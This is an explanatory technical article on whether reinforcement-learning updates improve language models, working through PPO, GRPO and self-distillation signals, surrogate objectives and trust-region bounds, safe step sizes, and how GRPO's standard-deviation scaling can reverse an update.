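# Does a reinforcement-learning update make a language model better? Local training signals, sampling noise and ways to check

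## What happens in one update, and what would it mean for the update to help?

Large language models generate text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random according to probabilities the model computes from the text so far. Developers first train a model to predict existing text, and many then add a stage of reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model responds to a set of prompts, a program or a second model scores the responses, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. Developers rely on this stage especially for mathematics, programming and the use of software tools, where a computer can check the result.

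Reinforcement learning changes a model through a long series of small updates, each computed from a limited sample of responses. An update that looks right on the sample can leave the model no better at the task as a whole, or make it worse. The usual algorithms have no step to detect this.

In reinforcement learning, researchers call the model a policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible response to a prompt a probability. The policy is usually written π_θ, where θ stands for the model's parameters, and π_θ(y | q) is the probability of response y to prompt q. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats a complete response as a single choice with a single reward, which suits tasks where only the final answer counts.

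### One turn of the cycle

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the procedure as "sample a completion, verify it, and update." For example, the prompt might be *How many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5?* There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, but this counts the 6 multiples of 15 twice, so subtracting them once gives the correct answer, 47. A weak model will often omit the subtraction and answer 53.

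The algorithm first draws a batch of prompts from the training set, including the divisibility prompt, and the current policy generates several responses to each. In *Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on about 7,500 competition problems. Most of their runs used batches of 128 prompts with 8 responses each, or 1,024 responses per batch. Suppose two of the eight responses to the divisibility prompt end in 47 and six end in 53.

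A verifier, which can be a program or a model, then gives each response a reward, typically 1 for success and 0 for failure. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) distinguishes answer checkers, which extract the final answer and compare it with a reference; execution-based checkers, which run a program against tests or put a proof through a proof checker; and language models that judge a response against a reference. An answer checker is enough here because it only has to check whether the final answer is 47.

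The algorithm uses the scores to compute a local signal, which determines which tokens should become more or less likely and by how much. It then changes the parameters slightly. Wang and colleagues used a learning rate of one millionth and split each batch in two, taking a separate step on each half. All the steps taken on one batch count as one update. The updated model then generates responses to the next batch, and the cycle repeats.

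That next batch contains different prompts. With 7,500 problems and 128 in each batch, the divisibility question appears again after nearly sixty updates on average, and by then the model has changed for many other reasons.

### Expected reward and policy improvement

The natural way to judge an update is by expected reward, the average reward the policy would get over all prompts and all responses it might give.

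J(θ) = E[R(q, y)], with q drawn from the prompts and y from π_θ(· | q)

R(q, y) is the reward for response y to prompt q. On the divisibility prompt alone, with rewards of 0 and 1 and a verifier that makes no mistakes, J is simply the probability that the model's response ends in 47. Wang and colleagues define policy improvement as the change in this quantity across one update:

ΔJ = J(θ_new) − J(θ_old)

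An update helps if ΔJ is positive. The gain over a whole training run is the sum of ΔJ over its updates, so other updates have to make up for any decrease in J that a harmful one causes.

Nobody can compute J for a language model. Responses in Wang and colleagues' experiments could run to 4,096 tokens, and the average covers every text of that length or less that the model might generate, nearly all of which it never will. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, gives the practical substitute, which is the average reward over the B responses in a batch:

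Ĵ(θ) = (1/B) · Σ R(q_i, y_i)

This is only an estimate. If the model's true chance of solving the divisibility prompt is one in four, eight responses will contain exactly two correct ones about 31% of the time and none about 10% of the time. ΔJ is harder to estimate than J because it is the difference between two such averages and a single small update usually changes J very little.

A positive ΔJ is also a fairly weak standard. J averages over prompts, so it can rise while the model gets worse at the divisibility question, provided the model gains more on other prompts. Huang and colleagues prove that even on a single prompt, J can rise while the best response becomes less likely. In their example, the starting model needs at most six attempts on average to produce a best response. REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm of this family, then raises expected reward steadily, but the probability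 of a best response shrinks until it is exponentially small, and training stalls. Sampling noise isn't the cause, because the example uses exact gradients. The example does require partial credit, because with rewards of only 0 and 1 on a single prompt, J is the probability of a best response. The example is a worst case and doesn't show how often real training behaves this way.

### Three local signals

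With J out of reach, each algorithm works from what the batch supplies. Lambert gives the basic rule, which applies to every token in every sampled response:

change in θ ∝ A · ∇ log π_θ(token | prompt and earlier tokens)

The gradient term is the direction to move the parameters to make the token more probable. A is the advantage, which measures how much better a response or token did than some baseline. A positive advantage pushes the token's probability up, a negative one pushes it down, and its size sets the strength of the push. REINFORCE without a baseline uses the reward itself in place of A. Huang and colleagues point out that with rewards of 0 and 1, the gradient estimate is then zero unless the batch contains a correct response.

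Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, gives each token its own advantage. A second network, the value model V, predicts the final reward from the text so far. The elementary quantity is the change in that prediction when a token arrives, plus any reward r_t that arrives with it:

δ_t = r_t + V(text after the token) − V(text before the token)

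If a response to the divisibility prompt has reached "33 + 20" and the predicted reward rises from 0.3 to 0.8 when a minus sign follows, δ for the minus sign is 0.5. PPO usually takes a weighted sum of this and later differences as the token's advantage. It then compares the token's probability under the new and old policies through their ratio ρ, and maximises the average over tokens of

min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

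where clip holds the ratio between the two limits and ε is often 0.2. Suppose the old policy gave that minus sign a probability of 0.10. With a positive advantage, the objective stops growing once the probability passes 0.12, so the token supplies no reason to push further. It can still drift past that point, because pushes on other tokens change the same parameters. The expression is a surrogate objective: a stand-in for expected reward that the algorithm can compute from the old policy's samples, and theory ties a gain in it to a gain in J only while the policy stays close to the old one. On seven simulated robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues scored a random policy at 0 and the best result at 1. PPO with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. With no clipping or other penalty the average was −0.39, because on one task training left the policy far worse than it had been at the start.

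Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does without the value model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced it, compares each response with the other responses to the same prompt, which together form a group:

A_i = (R_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

In the divisibility group, two of the eight responses succeed, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and each incorrect one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so the sound opening "33 + 20" gets +1.73 if the response goes on to subtract 6, but −0.58 if it stops at 53. If all eight responses succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the group produces no signal. GRPO uses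 the same clipped ratio as PPO but computes the advantage differently.

Self-distillation draws on more than a score. In the version that Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, propose, the model first responds as usual. The algorithm then puts feedback f into the prompt, such as an error message or a correct response from the same group, and has the same model recompute the probability of each token in the original response. The model with the feedback in view is the self-teacher, and the signal for a token is a difference of log-probabilities:

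A(token) = log π_θ(token | q, f, earlier tokens) − log π_θ(token | q, earlier tokens)

One of the failed responses might continue "33 + 20" with an equals sign, to which the model gave a probability of 0.60. With a correct solution in view, the probability drops to 0.15, so the advantage is log(0.15/0.60), or about −1.39. The minus sign's probability rises from 0.10 to 0.70, so its advantage is about +1.95. These advantages target the point where the response went wrong, which a single reward for the whole text cannot do. In Hübotter and colleagues' own example, the model wrote a short program that returns the numbers from 1 to n, the feedback was not to include n, and only a few tokens received negative values.

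However, seeing the solution does not always make the self-teacher a better guide. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) tested this by continuing from about 150 points per model where an attempted solution had verifiably gone wrong. Using the self-teacher to choose the continuation raised the success rate from 57.4% to 63.1% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, but made no reliable difference for models with 4 and 8 billion.

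### Open-loop and closed-loop training

All three signals specify what to make more or less likely, but nothing in the cycle checks whether the last update worked. Wang and colleagues call this open-loop training, after the engineering term for a system that acts without measuring the result, such as a heater on a timer. Closed-loop training would measure what an update did to the policy and use that measurement to adjust what happens next, as a thermostat does with temperature. The data for this measurement is already available, because the next batch comes from the updated model and the verifier scores it anyway. Ordinary methods use those scores only to compute the next local signal. Policy Improvement Policy Optimization (PIPO), which Wang and colleagues propose, also uses them to strengthen or weaken the previous update. Developers do test models during training, but they normally use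 the results to make their own decisions about the run, not as part of the update rule.

Open-loop training often works well. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, plain GRPO raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 30.6% to 43.9%, so its updates must have helped on balance. But a run can also finish without improving the model. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a study of models that pass text through the same layers several times, reports six reinforcement-learning runs, one of which produced a clear improvement. That run raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 35.3 to 47.3 in 140 steps. Another run, on the harder MATH problems, moved the score from 55.7 to 55.2, which is within evaluation error. The paper attributes the difference to how often the models were already right. About 77% of the second model's training responses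 were correct, against about 30% of the first's, so many of the second model's groups were uniform or nearly so and gave almost no signal. This is plausible, though the two runs also used different starting models and problems.

Too little signal is fairly harmless, but a strong signal can mislead in several ways. The samples come from the old policy, so too large a step can change the policy so much that they no longer indicate how to improve it. GRPO's division by the standard deviation distorts the weighting of prompts. In a simplified analysis, Wang and colleagues find that among mixed groups the scaling of the update grows without limit as a prompt's success rate approaches 0 or 1. Sampling noise can also mislead, because a batch holds only a handful of the possible responses to each prompt, and the update reinforces tokens that happen to appear in the successful ones whether or not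 they contributed.

Feedback can also be wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of widely used mathematics verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. A self-teacher with extra information may set targets that the model cannot reach without that information. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, considers extra information safe only if the model could reconstruct it from what will be available to it in use. Developers also usually generate responses with one program, the inference engine, and compute updates with another, the training engine. *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies* (Liang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the two can assign different probabilities to the same text even with identical parameters, so an update that improves the policy in the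 training engine may not improve the policy that people use.

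## When does improving the local objective guarantee a better policy?

An algorithm has to estimate how good a new policy is from responses that the old policy generated. Improving the local objective guarantees a better policy only if the advantages are exact and the policy changes very little. For long responses, the guarantee covers only changes far smaller than the limits developers set.

A small example shows why. Suppose a response has two tokens and earns a reward of 1 if exactly one of them is "A", and 0 otherwise. The old policy makes each token "A" independently with probability 0.1. Exactly one "A" appears with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, so J = 0.18.

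### The performance difference identity

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved an exact formula for the difference between two policies' expected rewards. They wrote it for tasks that continue indefinitely and count later rewards for less. For a response that ends and then earns a single reward, it becomes

J(new) − J(old) = E[ Σ_t A_old(s_t, y_t) ], with the response y drawn from the new policy

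Here the state s_t is the prompt plus all the tokens before position t. The exact advantage of the next token, A_old, is the expected final reward after that token minus the expected final reward before it, if the old policy generates the rest.

The proof uses the fact that, within a response, the expected reward after one token is also the expected reward before the next, so the intermediate values cancel. This leaves the reward the response earned minus the expected reward under the old policy at the start. Averaging this difference over the new policy's responses gives J(new) − J(old).

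In the example, the expected reward before the first token is 0.18. Opening with "A" raises it to 0.9, because the old policy will probably follow with something else. The advantage of that first token is therefore +0.72. Any other opening lowers the expected reward to 0.1, an advantage of −0.08. After an opening "A", a second "A" has an advantage of −0.9 and any other token +0.1. After a different opening, "A" has an advantage of +0.9 and any other token −0.1.

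Now suppose an update raises both probabilities of "A" to 0.2. The first token's average advantage is 0.2 × 0.72 − 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.08. The second token's average advantage is −0.1 after an "A" and +0.1 after anything else. The new policy opens with "A" 20% of the time, so the second token's overall average is 0.2 × (−0.1) + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.06. The two averages add up to 0.14, which equals the rise in J from 0.18 to 0.32.

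The identity implies that J cannot fall if the new policy's average advantage is zero or better in every state. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) points out that estimation and approximation errors will usually leave some states where the average advantage is negative. In the example, the state after an opening "A" is one of them.

### The surrogate and the missing term

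The identity averages over the new policy's responses, and the algorithm doesn't have any of those while it is still computing the update. The surrogate gets round this by combining the new policy's token probabilities with the old policy's states:

L = E[ Σ_t Σ_a π_new(a | s_t) · A_old(s_t, a) ], with the states s_t taken from the old policy's responses

L is the surrogate's estimate of ΔJ. The product ρ · A in PPO's objective is a way to estimate it from sampled tokens.

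For the update to 0.2, the first token still contributes 0.08 to the surrogate gain. But the old policy opens with "A" only 10% of the time, so the second token contributes 0.1 × (−0.1) + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.08 instead of 0.06. The surrogate gain is 0.16, and the true gain is 0.14.

A little algebra shows where the difference comes from. Let x and y be the probabilities that the first and second tokens are "A". Then J = x(1 − y) + (1 − x)y = x + y − 2xy, and changing the probabilities by Δx and Δy gives

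ΔJ = (1 − 2y)Δx + (1 − 2x)Δy − 2ΔxΔy

The first two terms are the surrogate gain, which is 0.8Δx + 0.8Δy when both probabilities start at 0.1. The surrogate leaves out −2ΔxΔy, the effect of changing both probabilities at once.

| New probability of "A" for both tokens | Surrogate gain | Missing term, −2ΔxΔy | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +0.16 | −0.02 | +0.14 |
| 0.5 | +0.64 | −0.32 | +0.32 |
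| 0.9 | +1.28 | −1.28 | 0 |
| 1 | +1.44 | −1.62 | −0.18 |

When the probability of choosing "A" for each token is 0.9, the surrogate implies an expected reward of 1.46, although no response can earn more than 1. When the probability is 1, every response is "A" followed by "A" and earns nothing. The surrogate gain still grows until that point, because each token's value is calculated as if the old policy had chosen the other token. Better estimates would not help, because every advantage is already exact, with no sampling noise.

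Smaller steps help because halving both changes halves the surrogate gain but cuts the missing term to a quarter. The surrogate gain must therefore exceed the missing term if the step is small enough. In general, the surrogate and J have the same gradient at the old policy. Schulman and colleagues note that this gives no guidance on how large a step is safe.

### A lower bound on the improvement

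Kakade and Langford gave the first answer, for updates in which the new policy follows a candidate policy with a small probability α and the old policy otherwise. The result uses the candidate's average advantage 𝔸 in the old policy's states, the largest possible reward R and the discount factor γ (the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay). Setting α to (1 − γ)𝔸/4R guarantees a gain of at least 𝔸²/8R. These mixed policies are awkward for neural networks because every update adds another policy to the mix.

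Schulman and colleagues extended the result to any new policy:

J(new) ≥ J(old) + L − [4γ·A_max / (1 − γ)²] · D²

A_max is the largest advantage in absolute value. D is the largest total variation distance between the old and new policies in any state. This distance is the amount of probability that moves from some tokens to others. For example, if the probability of the token "A" rises from 0.1 to 0.2 and no other token becomes more likely, the distance is 0.1.

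The last term is a penalty large enough to cover the worst-case error from what the surrogate leaves out. It depends on D² for the same reason that the missing term in the example is a product of two changes. In the proof, the two policies choose tokens side by side and disagree at any position with probability at most D. The surrogate accounts for the first disagreement, so an error requires at least two disagreements, which has probability of order D². If L is larger than the penalty, J must rise. Leaving the policy unchanged makes both terms zero, so an algorithm that maximises L minus the penalty at every update can never lower J.

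The guarantee requires exact advantages and a limit on change in every state, including states that no sampled response reached. Schulman and colleagues acknowledge that their theory ignores errors in the advantages, and that the penalty derived from it would make steps very small. Their practical algorithm, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), therefore lacks the strict guarantee. It replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on how far the policy may move, and it measures the average change over sampled states instead of the maximum. Using the maximum was practical on only one task, balancing a pole on a cart, where that version worked about as well as TRPO but learned somewhat more slowly.

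*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) proves that bounding the average change still limits how much worse an update can make the policy, though this is a weaker guarantee than improvement. Language-model researchers also replace the worst case with an average. For example, *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) states the bound with the worst-case change over prompts, then uses an average over the batch because the worst case is too hard to compute.

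Kakade and Langford did allow for inexact advantages. Their algorithm estimates the candidate policy's average advantage to a chosen accuracy, updates only if the estimate is high enough, and otherwise stops. With high probability, every update it makes improves the policy. But the number of samples it needs grows with the square of the number of available actions, which for a language model is the size of its vocabulary. Ordinary training doesn't include this check, and noise in the estimated gradient is another cause of harmful updates.

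### What clipping keeps of the guarantee

PPO uses neither the penalty nor TRPO's limit. Its clipped objective matches the surrogate for very small changes and never exceeds it for larger ones. Schulman and colleagues call it a pessimistic bound in the PPO paper, but it is a lower bound on the surrogate, not on J. If the surrogate is much too high, as in the last two rows of the table, the clipped objective can be much too high as well.

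Under ideal conditions, though, PPO with clipping keeps the full guarantee of steady improvement. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) notes that PPO inherits this guarantee from a more general theory called mirror learning, even though the clipped objective does not define a formal trust region (a set of policies close enough to the old one for the surrogate to be reliable).

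Suppose an optimiser had exact advantages and could choose the token probabilities in each state separately. Leaving a state's probabilities unchanged gives a clipped objective of zero there, so the best choice gives at least zero. The unclipped average advantage is at least as high as the clipped objective, so it is also at least zero in every state, and by the identity J cannot fall. But a language model uses the same parameters in every state, so a change that helps in one state can do harm in another. The two-token policy is an extreme case because it has to use the same probabilities for the second token whatever the first one was.

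Clipping also doesn't guarantee that the new policy stays close to the old one. Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020) point out in *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* that a single large step can overshoot the clipping limit by any amount, and that the clipped token then contributes no gradient to bring the policy back.

They also built a toy problem with 100 actions, half with no reward, half with a reward of about 0.5, and a single best action with a reward of 1. PPO with clipping settled on mediocre actions in about half of its runs. Cutting the learning rate by a factor of 100 still left 15% of runs stuck, but replacing clipping with a penalty on policy change solved the problem in all 20 runs. The failure here is missing the best action rather than a fall in J, but of the two versions, only the one with the penalty has a convergence guarantee in this kind of setting.

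*Mirror Learning* (2022) says that PPO violates the core principles of trust-region methods because it fails to constrain the size of the update, but that PPO has stabilised training on a wide variety of tasks. The evidence for PPO's clipping is therefore mostly experimental.

### Measurements on simulated robots

In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) tested whether the surrogate and the true reward rise together. They trained small neural networks to control simulated robots, including a humanoid. At several points in training, they moved the policy by varying amounts in the direction of the algorithm's update. For each amount, they estimated the true reward from a million state-action pairs, whereas standard implementations use about 2,000 for an update.

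Early in training, the surrogate and the true reward mostly agreed. Later, with the usual number of samples, the researchers often found directions that raised the surrogate and lowered the true reward. Far larger samples brought TRPO's surrogate much closer to the true reward. PPO's steps still consistently led to lower reward in the landscapes the researchers examined, so sampling noise cannot fully explain the mismatch.

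The assumption of exact advantages failed too. On a walking task, the value network's predictions were off by about 50%, even though the network did well on the prediction problem it was trained on. The robots still improved overall, so a run can evidently make progress while many of its individual steps follow a misleading surrogate. These results don't establish how often this happens in language models, because the experiments used small networks learning continuous movements from scratch.

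### The bound for long responses

The 2015 bound does not apply directly to language models. Developers normally count the final reward in full however long the response is, so γ = 1 and the penalty involves division by zero. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derived a version for responses of at most T tokens:

ΔJ ≥ L − 2ξ·T(T − 1)·D²

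Here ξ is the largest reward in absolute value. In the two-token example, T = 2, ξ = 1 and D is the change Δ in each probability, so the penalty is 4Δ², twice the true missing term. Raising both probabilities to 0.2 therefore guarantees a gain of at least 0.12, close to the true gain of 0.14. The guaranteed gain falls to zero when both probabilities reach 0.5, while the true gain stays positive until they reach 0.9.

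The bound gets much weaker as responses get longer. At 4,096 tokens, the limit in the PIPO experiments, the penalty is about 33.5 million times D². If the surrogate gain is one percentage point, the bound guarantees an improvement only if the update moves less than about 0.000017 of the policy's probability in every state. A larger change may still help, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

Qi and colleagues also prove a bound without the factor of T²:

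ΔJ ≥ L − 4ξ·D̄

D̄ is the total variation distance summed over the tokens of a response and averaged over the old policy's responses. The paper describes this form of the bound as tighter for long responses and closer to what PPO controls. The bound can limit the damage from an update, but it can never show that an update helps. Moving a given amount of probability can change the average reward by only a limited amount, so the surrogate gain is at most 2ξ·D̄ and the right-hand side is never above zero. For the update to 0.2, the right-hand side is 0.16 − 0.80 = −0.64, although the true gain is 0.14.

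The paper's more practical point is that PPO's clipping allows much larger changes in probability for common tokens than for rare ones. The total variation distance in a state depends on the probabilities of all possible tokens, but clipping depends only on the probability ratio for the sampled token. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100, far outside the usual limits, although hardly any probability has moved. If a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is about 0.81, which is inside the limits, although 0.19 of the probability has moved.

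Their alternative, Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), keeps PPO's one-sided rule but blocks a push when the estimated distance between the two policies is too large. The simplest version estimates this distance using the absolute change in the sampled token's probability.

Qi and colleagues tested stability by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already sometimes solve, so a stable algorithm should approach 100% accuracy on them. Methods with no limit on policy change eventually collapsed despite a very low learning rate, while DPPO came close to a perfect score. The researchers then stabilised one of the collapsing methods with a minimal safeguard, which blocked updates to tokens with negative advantages once their probability had fallen by 0.5 or more. Raising this threshold to 0.8 failed to stabilise the method. The harmful updates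 made up at most 0.5% of the total.

DPPO also learned faster than GRPO in larger experiments, including several with a 30-billion-parameter model, and avoided the instability that affected the other methods. This is good evidence that limiting policy change matters, and that PPO's ratio is a poor way to limit it. It is weaker evidence about the surrogate's missing term, because the collapsing runs also had a growing mismatch between the training and inference engines, and the experiments followed reward over whole runs instead of measuring ΔJ for each update. The theorem does not explain why a threshold of 0.5 worked, because that is about 30,000 times the change that the bound allowed in the 4,096-token calculation.

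### A threshold for the step size

*On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR* (Suk and Duan, 2026) studies how far the parameters can move in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), instead of how far the probabilities can. Its main analysis covers a single prompt with rewards of 0 and 1, so J is the model's success rate on that prompt. An update moves the parameters by a step size η in a direction w of length at most 1.

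They define the gradient gap as the average gradient of log π_θ(y | q) over correct responses minus its average over incorrect ones. The true gradient of J is J(1 − J) times this gap, so the gap points in the direction of fastest improvement. The gap alignment, Δμ, is the inner product of the update direction w with the gap, and it is positive if w points at least partly in the gap's direction.

The analysis assumes that the gradient of log π_θ(y | q) never exceeds some length G, and that it changes by at most H times the distance the parameters move. If η is also at most 1/(2√H), then

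| change in log( J/(1 − J) ) − Δμ·η | ≤ (H + 8G²)·η²

The log-odds of success, log(J/(1 − J)), rises whenever J does. The gain is proportional to η, but the possible error grows with η². If η is no more than Δμ / (2(H + 8G²)), the error can cancel at most half of the gain, so the update must increase J.

Suk and Duan also prove that too large a step can make the success rate collapse, even when every update points the right way. In the case they construct, any fixed step size between 60Δμ/(H + G²) and 1/(2√(H + G²)) lowers the success rate at every update until it approaches zero. They call the threshold sharp, which is true in the sense that the largest step proved safe and the smallest step proved to cause collapse scale the same way with Δμ, G and H. But in the cases they consider, the second is between 540 and 960 times the first, and neither result covers the steps in between. The collapse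 result also applies only to the constructed case, so it doesn't show that large steps make every model collapse.

The two-token example shows how a step in the right direction can make the policy worse if it is too large. Raising "A" in both positions changes the two correct responses equally, since each has one "A". Among the incorrect responses, those with no "A" become rarer and the one with two becomes more common. A small step helps because responses with no "A" are 81% of the total at first, so their decline outweighs the increase in the double "A". With a large enough step, the double "A" dominates. More generally, overshooting is a danger when a step affects incorrect responses more unevenly than correct ones. Suk and Duan argue that this is likely in real models, because there are many different incorrect responses and often only a few correct ones.

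For responses made of many tokens, they assume similar limits on each token's gradient and on response length. When H is small, the safe step size is roughly proportional to

Δμ · (1 − J) / T

where T is now the typical response length. With the same alignment, doubling the length halves the safe step, and raising the success rate from 50% to 90% cuts it to a fifth. GRPO's effective step also shrinks with length if developers divide by response length, but it doesn't shrink fast enough as the model improves. Relative to the safe step, it is three times as large at a 90% success rate as at 50%, and about ten times as large at 99%. The paper suggests that this could explain why training sometimes stalls before reaching 100%.

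The experiments test only part of this theory. In a simulated problem with 100 actions and exact gradients, the success rate followed the predicted S-shaped curve as alignment accumulated. Some cases improved quickly and others hardly at all. Suk and Duan then used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on three sets of problems and found a similar relationship between accuracy and an approximate measure of accumulated alignment. They did not try different step sizes in these runs to find the point of collapse.

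A developer can't calculate the safe step exactly either, because G and H are unknown for a real model and the exact gap alignment depends on averages over all possible correct and incorrect responses. CAPO, a method that screens updates by their predicted change, therefore relies on estimates. The threshold also differs between prompts, so a step that is safe for one can be too large for another in the same batch.

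## Does scoring answers against each other point the update the wrong way?

For a single prompt, GRPO's average update points towards a higher success rate, at least in a simplified analysis. But GRPO gives some prompts more weight than others, so its average update across several prompts can lower expected reward. Sampling noise does not cause this, because the average covers every group of responses that the policy might generate.

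### The average update for one prompt

Take a prompt with success rate p, rewards of 0 and 1, and a group of G responses, k of which succeed. GRPO's formula gives each correct response an advantage of √((G − k)/k) and each incorrect one an advantage of −√(k/(G − k)). Leaving aside clipping and differences in response length, the group's update is the average of each response's advantage times the gradient of its log-probability. This simplifies to

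s · (g₊ − g₋), with s = √(k(G − k)) / G

Here g₊ is the average gradient over the group's correct responses, and g₋ is the average over its incorrect ones. The multiplier s is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) therefore describes disagreement within the group as the size of the update. When all the rewards are the same, s is zero.

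On average, g₊ − g₋ equals the gradient gap from Suk and Duan's analysis, and the true gradient of the success rate, ∇p, is p(1 − p) times that gap. Averaging over the possible values of k gives

average GRPO update = f(p) · ∇p, with f(p) = E[√(k(G − k))] / (G · p(1 − p))

The factor f(p) is always positive, so the average update for one prompt has the right direction but the wrong length. Wang and colleagues prove a version of this formula that averages only over mixed groups, so they also divide by the probability that a group is mixed, 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

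### Does the factor blow up for very hard prompts?

That extra division makes a large difference when success is rare:

| Success rate | Share of groups of 8 that are mixed | Factor, mixed groups only | Factor, all groups of 8 | Factor, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 33.8 | 2.61 | 10.05 |
| 0.1 | 57.0% | 4.09 | 2.33 | 3.33 |
| 0.5 | 99.2% | 1.87 | 1.86 | 2.00 |

The figures are the same for very easy prompts, with a success rate of 0.99 instead of 0.01. The unlimited growth that Wang and colleagues describe applies only to the factor for mixed groups. The factor for all groups never exceeds √(G − 1), which is about 2.65 for groups of eight. A prompt with a success rate of 0.01 usually contributes nothing, but about one time in thirteen it contributes roughly 34 times its true gradient. The growth therefore reflects rare, oversized steps more than a large average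 bias.

Even these steps are large only relative to the prompt's true gradient, which is tiny. A group with one success has a multiplier s of 0.33, while an evenly split group has 0.5. Most of the increase in the factor also comes from excluding the uniform groups. If GRPO didn't divide by the standard deviation, its factor would be 7/8 for every prompt, but counting only mixed groups would make it appear to be 11.3 at a success rate of 0.01.

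Measurements from training fit this account. Hard and easy prompts differed mainly in how often they contributed to an update. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) reports that, in runs with groups of eight, the hardest prompts produced a usable update 2.14 times per run on average, compared with 5.26 for easy ones. When a hard prompt's group was mixed, dividing by the standard deviation scaled its advantages up by only about 17% more than for an easy prompt.

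Discarding uniform groups doesn't bring back the much larger factor either. Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization (DAPO), a variant of GRPO, discards them and fills the batch with groups from other prompts. A hard prompt still enters the batch only when its group is mixed, so the prompts keep the same relative weights as in the column for all groups. The much larger factor would apply only if the algorithm kept sampling the same prompt until it got a mixed group.

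Wang and colleagues also show a GRPO run in which gradient size spiked suddenly and accuracy fell, and their PIPO method steadied the run. Rare, oversized steps could have caused the spikes, but the formula isn't enough to confirm this because it measures each step relative to the prompt's true gradient, while the spikes are in the gradient's absolute size.

### The arcsine objective

As groups get larger, the factor approaches 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is the derivative of 2·arcsin(√p). In *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025) conclude that GRPO with large groups performs gradient ascent on the average of 2·arcsin(√p) over prompts, instead of the average success rate. Their result assumes one update per batch of responses, so that clipping has no effect.

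The arcsine function rises faster near the ends of the scale. Raising a success rate from 1% to 2% adds about 0.083 to the objective, but raising one from 50% to 51% adds only 0.020. For a single prompt, both objectives are highest at a success rate of 100%, although training may take a different path there. When many prompts share the same parameters and no policy solves every prompt, the two objectives can also be highest at different final policies.

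The tilt comes from this objective itself, so averaging over more responses can't remove it. Larger groups bring GRPO closer to the objective and so strengthen the average tilt, even though they make uniform groups rarer. At a success rate of 0.01, the factor for all groups rises from 2.6 with eight responses to about 8.3 with 128.

Some extra weight on hard prompts can be useful. Developers often care about pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that the gradient of pass@K is K(1 − p)^(K−1) times ∇p, where p is the success rate of a single attempt. With eight attempts, this multiplier is about 7.5 when p is 0.01 and 0.06 when p is 0.5. GRPO's weighting doesn't match this goal because it gives the same extra weight to prompts the model almost always solves.

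### How the rescaling can reverse an update

Suppose a model's success rates on two prompts depend on one shared parameter. The first rate is 0.1 and falls by 1.0 per unit increase in the parameter. The second is 0.5 and rises by 1.2 per unit. The average success rate therefore rises by (−1.0 + 1.2)/2 = 0.1 per unit, so a good update would increase the parameter.

With groups of eight, GRPO multiplies the first slope by 2.33 and the second by 1.86. Its average step is proportional to

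(−1.0 × 2.33 + 1.2 × 1.86) / 2 ≈ −0.05

GRPO therefore lowers the parameter on average. If it lowers it by 0.01, the first prompt's success rate rises from 10% to 11%, the second's falls from 50% to 48.8%, and the average falls from 30% to 29.9%. The arcsine objective rises, so GRPO is correctly improving its own objective. A larger batch would make the update point the wrong way more reliably, and very large groups would make the error bigger, with an average update of about −0.47 instead of −0.05.

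This reversal requires the gains on some prompts to be close in size to the losses on others. For groups of eight, the factor ranges only from about 1.86 to 2.65. With any number of prompts sharing one parameter, GRPO can therefore reverse the update only if the slopes of the prompts that gain add up to less than about 1.43 times the total for those that lose. Larger groups allow reversals when gains and losses are less evenly balanced. The example proves that reversals are possible, but their frequency in real training depends on how often updates help one prompt while hurting another.

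### Removing the standard deviation

The simplest remedy is to stop dividing by the standard deviation. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) propose this in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* and call it Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"). Each advantage becomes the reward minus the group's mean. The average update is then (G − 1)/G times the true gradient for every prompt, or 7/8 of it for groups of eight. In the two-prompt example, the average step becomes +0.0875, which has the right sign.

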